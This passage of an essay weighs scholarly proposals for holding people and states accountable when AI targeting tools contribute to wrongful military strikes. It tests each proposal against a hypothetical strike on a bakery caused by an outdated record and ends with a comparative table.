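But "we" can also make the gun sound like a comrade. A soldier who shouts "we'll shoot" is speaking for himself and the soldier next to him, and Erskine's point is that the gun isn't a comrade. Erskine's improved version has the same flaw, since a "counterpart" is someone of equal standing. The warning is also aimed at the trespasser. The operator may have heard it many times that month, or may not be able to hear it at all. A line on her own screen, such as "You are about to fire on a person", would reach her without suggesting that anyone else was involved.

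Nobody seems to have tested either wording. Holbrook and colleagues found that people deferred to a plain machine with a text box almost as often as to a talking humanoid, so removing human traits probably won't reduce deference much. Removing them could still make operators feel more responsible, but the experiment did not measure that.

Erskine extends the worry to chatbots in *Computer says, “war”*, written with Steven Miller, a security scholar at Harvard. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn that fluent language models seem to deliberate and reflect when they do neither, which may tempt leaders to hand over decisions about war. They overstate the case when they claim that such models always make things up and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. A model that answers most questions in a subject correctly isn't doing so by luck, and an officer who had been told otherwise would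 soon stop listening to warnings about the model.

Specific warnings are more useful. Lind needed to see "last checked 26 months ago" beside the program's score. That warning would have given her a reason to stop, though it has nothing to do with moral agency. No military is known to have banned human traits in targeting software, though the Geneva draft asks for interfaces that operators can understand.

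### Someone to answer for the machine's part

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Mitja Sienknecht considers decisions to go to war in which a machine plays a part. She fears that nobody will be responsible for the machine's part, because the machine can't bear responsibility and too many people contributed to the rest of the decision. She proposes "proxy responsibility", in which one actor takes responsibility for decisions made by a machine or another actor that cannot bear it itself.

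The proxy would be part of the state. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), an earlier conference paper of hers, looks for responsibility in the structures around the machine and argues that a more autonomous machine needs a denser web of responsibility. In *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), she suggests dividing the decision process into compartments and creating an "AI department" to connect the institutions and systems involved. Her article describes an AI oversight body that would create the conditions for holding individuals responsible as proxies.

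The best ground for blaming the proxy is that it took on the job of supervising something that can't answer for itself, not that it caused or wanted the harm. A parent answers for a small child who breaks a neighbour's window in much the same way. In the bakery case, an official in the AI department would have known before the war that the program hid the age of its records. After the strike, she would have to explain why the army was still using the program.

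One might object that the proxy had no responsibility to take over from the machine. If the program isn't an agent, it made no decision in the relevant sense. People chose a program that hid dates, and they are responsible for that in their own right. Saying that the proxy stands in for the machine could even revive the idea that part of the blame was the machine's. Sienknecht could answer that in a large bureaucracy many choices have no owner until somebody assigns one, and that her proposal assigns one in advance. This makes the proxy an ordinary official with a clear duty, which is a reasonable result.

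The practical danger is that everyone else becomes less careful. Lind's unit relied on the program to catch old records, and it could just as easily rely on the AI department. A weak department could also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for systems it had no power to stop. Sienknecht herself cautions that a substitute is never as good as the original, and discusses safeguards. Two seem essential: the department should be able to halt the use of a program, and commanders should keep all the duties they had before.

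No state is known to have set up such a body for decisions about war. The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm offices suggest that a minister who disliked the body could remove its staff and funding within a year, unless the law protected both.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a bolder proposal in 2022. Because nobody can predict everything an autonomous weapon will do, they would allow its use only if designers, developers and those who deploy it accept moral responsibility beforehand for its unforeseeable actions as well as the ones they intend. They call this a "moral gambit" because these people are betting on how the weapon will behave. The proposal is meant to stop armies from claiming that nobody has to answer for an action because nobody intended it.

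The responsibility must fall on individuals, and only on those who played a key role. Taddeo and Blanchard add conditions to make the bet a fair one:

- People must be able to interpret the system and assess how predictable it is.
- Those who accept responsibility must understand it as well as possible.
- Each use must be necessary, and must follow an analysis of risks and benefits.
- The army must have a process for finding mistakes and making up for them, and must audit both the weapon and the way it buys and deploys it.

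They also limit the gambit to non-lethal uses, so it would not cover a weapon meant to kill.

In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski imagines Jay, a high-ranking military official who accepted responsibility for a non-lethal weapon that then unexpectedly injured people. Chomanski argues that Jay's responsibility means little unless he faces some consequence for it, such as a trial or at least damage to his career or reputation, and doubts that Jay would face any.

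His main example is the 2021 Kabul drone strike, for which the Pentagon punished nobody. He also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that the American military justice system relied on soldiers' own accounts and let commanders block prosecutions, even when the commanders' own judgement was in question. Outsiders could do little to make up for this, as only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010.

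American law has improved since the Amnesty report. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges for murder, manslaughter and some other serious crimes. But commanders still decide whether to bring charges for dereliction of duty, which are much more likely after a mistaken strike. Chomanski's evidence is also almost all American, though other armies have similar reasons to be lenient with their own officers.

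Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that an army that never holds anyone to the gambit hasn't met their conditions, and so isn't permitted to use the weapon. That reply is consistent, but it would rule out most of the armies likely to want such a weapon. Chomanski accepts that an unenforced gambit has some value, because Jay may hold himself responsible, and outsiders who know his name can blame him and ask why his superiors don't.

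It is also unclear whether people can become blameworthy by agreeing to be. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* compares taking responsibility to giving consent, which changes what others may do to us simply because we say so. It rejects the view that a commander can make himself liable to blame and punishment ahead of time, but argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after the event. Someone who is answerable owes the victims an explanation and a response, but need not deserve punishment.

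The weaker version is easier to accept. If Jay took every reasonable precaution, he doesn't deserve to go to prison for bad luck, whatever he signed. He also may not have signed freely, if refusing would have meant losing a promotion. And if he deployed a weapon he knew was too unpredictable, he is already at fault for that. The gambit therefore adds little to our reasons for blaming him, though it does give the victims someone to ask. No military is known to have adopted it.

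*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a more modest document, an "advance control directive" in which a commander sets out what an autonomous system may do once events move too fast for anyone to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient can write an advance care directive saying what doctors may do if she can no longer decide. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, similarly argues that limits and targeting parameters set before launch can keep responsibility clear, even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards. Armies already do some of this. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons to finish their attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions.

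An advance directive can also give the commander a new excuse. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that when someone authorises an attack long before it happens, he can later say he knew nothing about what the system did. A directive also goes out of date, as any record does. One that listed the warehouse as a lawful target would have authorised the same eleven deaths. The army could deal with both problems by making every authorisation expire. If approval to strike a building lapsed unless somebody had confirmed the building's use within, say, the past 30 days, the commander would have to say who had confirmed it.

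### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers who worked together in Delft, proposed a definition in 2018. They adapted a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza of what it takes for a person to control her own acts. On that theory, the act must come from a process that responds to reasons, and the process must be her own. For a system made up of people and machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, and both are necessary:

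- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the environment in which it operates.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands two things, or is in a position to. She must grasp what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. She must also grasp that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects because of her role.

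Neither condition depends on whether a person presses a button. Lind pressed one, but the army lacked meaningful control over the strike because it failed the tracking condition. The most important fact about the building, that people baked bread in it, made no difference to what the army did. The army may have met the tracing condition, if somebody at headquarters could have found out how the program treated old records. A weapon that fires without approval could meet both conditions if it reliably held back when the facts called for restraint and somebody understood it well enough. Bode similarly criticizes rules that merely add a human at the end of the process, where the person risks being "ornamental".

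Critics can ask whose reasons count, since a fast targeting process responds very well to the reasons of a minister who wants a thousand strikes in a day. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, but decent people disagree about how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and the definition sets no minimum level of tracking.

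Tracking can still be tested in cases where nobody disagrees. An army could slip files into its reviewers' workload that describe real military sites but include recent pictures of a school or a bakery. If the reviewers approve 14 out of 20, the process isn't tracking the facts. Even if they catch all 20, the army shouldn't be too confident, since a process that misses one such file in eight would still catch all 20 about 7% of the time. With 300 planted files, it would almost never catch them all. The test takes up reviewers' time, and they may become more careful while they know about it, but these are minor drawbacks.

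No military is known to have adopted tracking and tracing as a standard. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, compares the phrases that armed forces use instead. Britain's rules of November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", and its wider doctrine speaks of "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, include the line "clear human responsibility shall apply". Australia has endorsed an international political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), and its defence force has published its own policy settings. A commander could satisfy most of these phrases by having someone like Lind approve each file.

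Governments have been firmer about nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller note that Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions to use them, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. But a president could make the final decision and still base it on AI-generated intelligence that he could neither understand nor check, so the pledges don't ensure that the decision will be well informed.

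### Making states pay

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, puts less emphasis on finding a guilty person. In 2016 she pointed out that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having intended it. She proposed treating such violations as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer must pay compensation rather than go to prison. Some torts require no proof of fault. For example, a company that blasts rock with dynamite may have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall, however careful it was.

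War torts would make states liable for harm in war even when nobody has committed a crime. States are already liable for unlawful attacks even when no individual is guilty, but victims rarely find a court that will hear their claims. In 2022 Crootof widened her proposal into an international scheme under which states would pay for the harm their attacks do to civilians, regardless of whether the attack was lawful or which weapon they used.

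The wider version is better because people who bomb the wrong building by honest mistake usually escape conviction too. A scheme limited to autonomous weapons would pay nothing to the bakers' families, because a person approved the strike. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, explains that he defends autonomous weapons by comparing their mistakes with those of people.

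Strict liability could also make armies more careful. Suppose a state had to pay $200,000 for each civilian it killed. Checking a list of 1,000 targets for 15 minutes each might cost $25,000 in salaries, so the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one death for every eight such lists. At the same rate, the bakery alone would have cost the state $2.2 million. But this works only if the money comes out of a budget that the planners care about, because a commander may never notice a payment from the treasury.

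The main risk is that payment replaces blame. A rich state could treat civilian deaths as a running cost, pay promptly and consider the matter closed. In 2015, a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija set off an explosion that killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands later paid more than €4 million for projects in the town, but did not accept liability or compensate individual families. The US Congress similarly allows the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments that admit no fault. These payments are the closest states have come to adopting war torts, but they leave out the main point of Crootof's scheme, which is that states would be obliged to pay.

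Crootof's supporters can reply that payment doesn't prevent a trial. Payment might make investigations more honest, because an army that owes the same amount whether or not it was careless has less to gain from denying carelessness. But the army would still have a reason to deny that its bombs killed anyone, as US Africa Command has often done in Somalia. Families would no longer have to prove fault, but somebody would have to prove whose strike it was. And the people who approved the strike might never have to explain it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state can settle its legal responsibility to other states without being obliged to show the record of the decision to its parliament, an independent body or the public.

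A claims body could handle compensation. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, a United Nations commission paid about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, mostly out of Iraqi oil revenue. But the Security Council imposed that scheme on a state that had just lost a war, and the governments that carry out most air strikes today are unlikely to submit to one voluntarily.

### Logs and outside auditors

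Every proposal so far depends on somebody finding out what happened. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for an American national security commission, recommends audit trails that would let an investigator or a military tribunal re-create an attack. It also recommends that departments name in advance who is accountable for a system's results and who is accountable for its maintenance and auditing. It acknowledges that this would cost money and take a lot of work.

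Logs help when people conclude that nobody is responsible only because they can't tell who is. But an army that keeps its own logs and audits itself can decide not to look. Independent auditors would need access to the records and the right to publish at least their conclusions, and they should not owe their jobs to the officers they audit.

Auditors should be able to search military records themselves, because an auditor who can only ask for records depends on officials remembering what they kept. A commission on the Hawija strike, led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former Dutch justice minister, published its findings in January 2025, nearly ten years after the strike. It criticised the Netherlands for relying on American intelligence without asking enough about the surrounding neighbourhood. Two months later, the defence ministry announced that it had found footage of the aftermath that it had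 believed lost.

Secrecy is a fair reason not to publish logs, but a weaker reason to keep them from auditors with security clearance, since parliamentary committees in several countries already examine secret intelligence work. Officers may also start filling the log with safe phrases to satisfy the auditor. Planted test files would help here too, because an officer who approved a strike on a former ammunition store that is now a bakery would have missed the error, however carefully the log entry was worded.

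Sometimes there will be no log. In Erskine and Miller's summary of her argument, the political scientist Sarah Logan expects AI to displace the meetings and memos that investigators now use to reconstruct a decision to go to war. She would borrow from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which allow judges to apportion accountability without internal records or complete certainty. One could go further and count a missing log against the army that should have kept it, so that the army would gain nothing by failing to keep one. Doing the same to an individual like Lind, who has no control over what the army stores, would be unfair.

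The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for auditable methods and documentation, and NATO's principles call for traceability. No state is known to give an outside body regular access to its targeting logs.

### The bakery strike under each proposal

The record behind the strike on the bakery was two years old, and a recent picture would have shown delivery vans and flour sacks. The proposals that do the most for the bakers are therefore those that give someone a duty to check the record, and the time and power to do it. Proposals designed for unpredictable machines, such as the moral gambit, do the least, because the strike doesn't involve one. The table extends several proposals beyond their intended uses.

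| Proposal | Who would have had which duty beforehand | Who answers afterwards | What stays uncovered | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing doesn't reduce responsibility (Erskine) | Lind and every other reviewer: to check the record as if alone | Each of them, according to what they knew and could do | The clerk, who took no part in the attack | Not as a rule for reviewers |
| Better tools enlarge duties (Erskine) | Headquarters: to find out how many records are out of date | Headquarters, and whoever chose the program | How much to expect of Lind, who gained speed and lost understanding | No |
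| Design that doesn't suggest an agent (Erskine) | Supplier and ministry: to show the program's limits, including the record's age | Both, if they left this out | Reviewers who see the date and click anyway | In single products, such as the Super aEgis II |
| Proxy responsibility (Sienknecht) | AI department: to notice that the program hides dates, and halt its use | The responsible official, alongside the commanders | A department with no power to halt anything | No |
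| Moral gambit (Taddeo and Blanchard) | Named designers and commanders: to understand the program and accept its surprises | Those who accepted | All lethal strikes, which the proposal excludes | No |
| Limits set in advance | Commander: to let approval lapse unless someone confirms the building's use | The commander who set the limit or left it out | Changes between the last check and the strike | In part, for autonomous weapons |
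| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Headquarters: to show that a change of use would stop a strike, and that someone understands the program | The person who understood it, or those who failed to appoint one | Disputes over how much risk to civilians is acceptable | Only in looser wording |
| War torts (Crootof) | The state: no new duty to check, but a financial reason to | The state, which pays the families | Who was at fault, and why | Only as voluntary payments |
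| Logs and independent audit | Ministry: to keep records and let auditors search them | Whoever the records implicate, if someone acts on them | Anyone whose duty was never assigned | Logs in principle, outside audit no |
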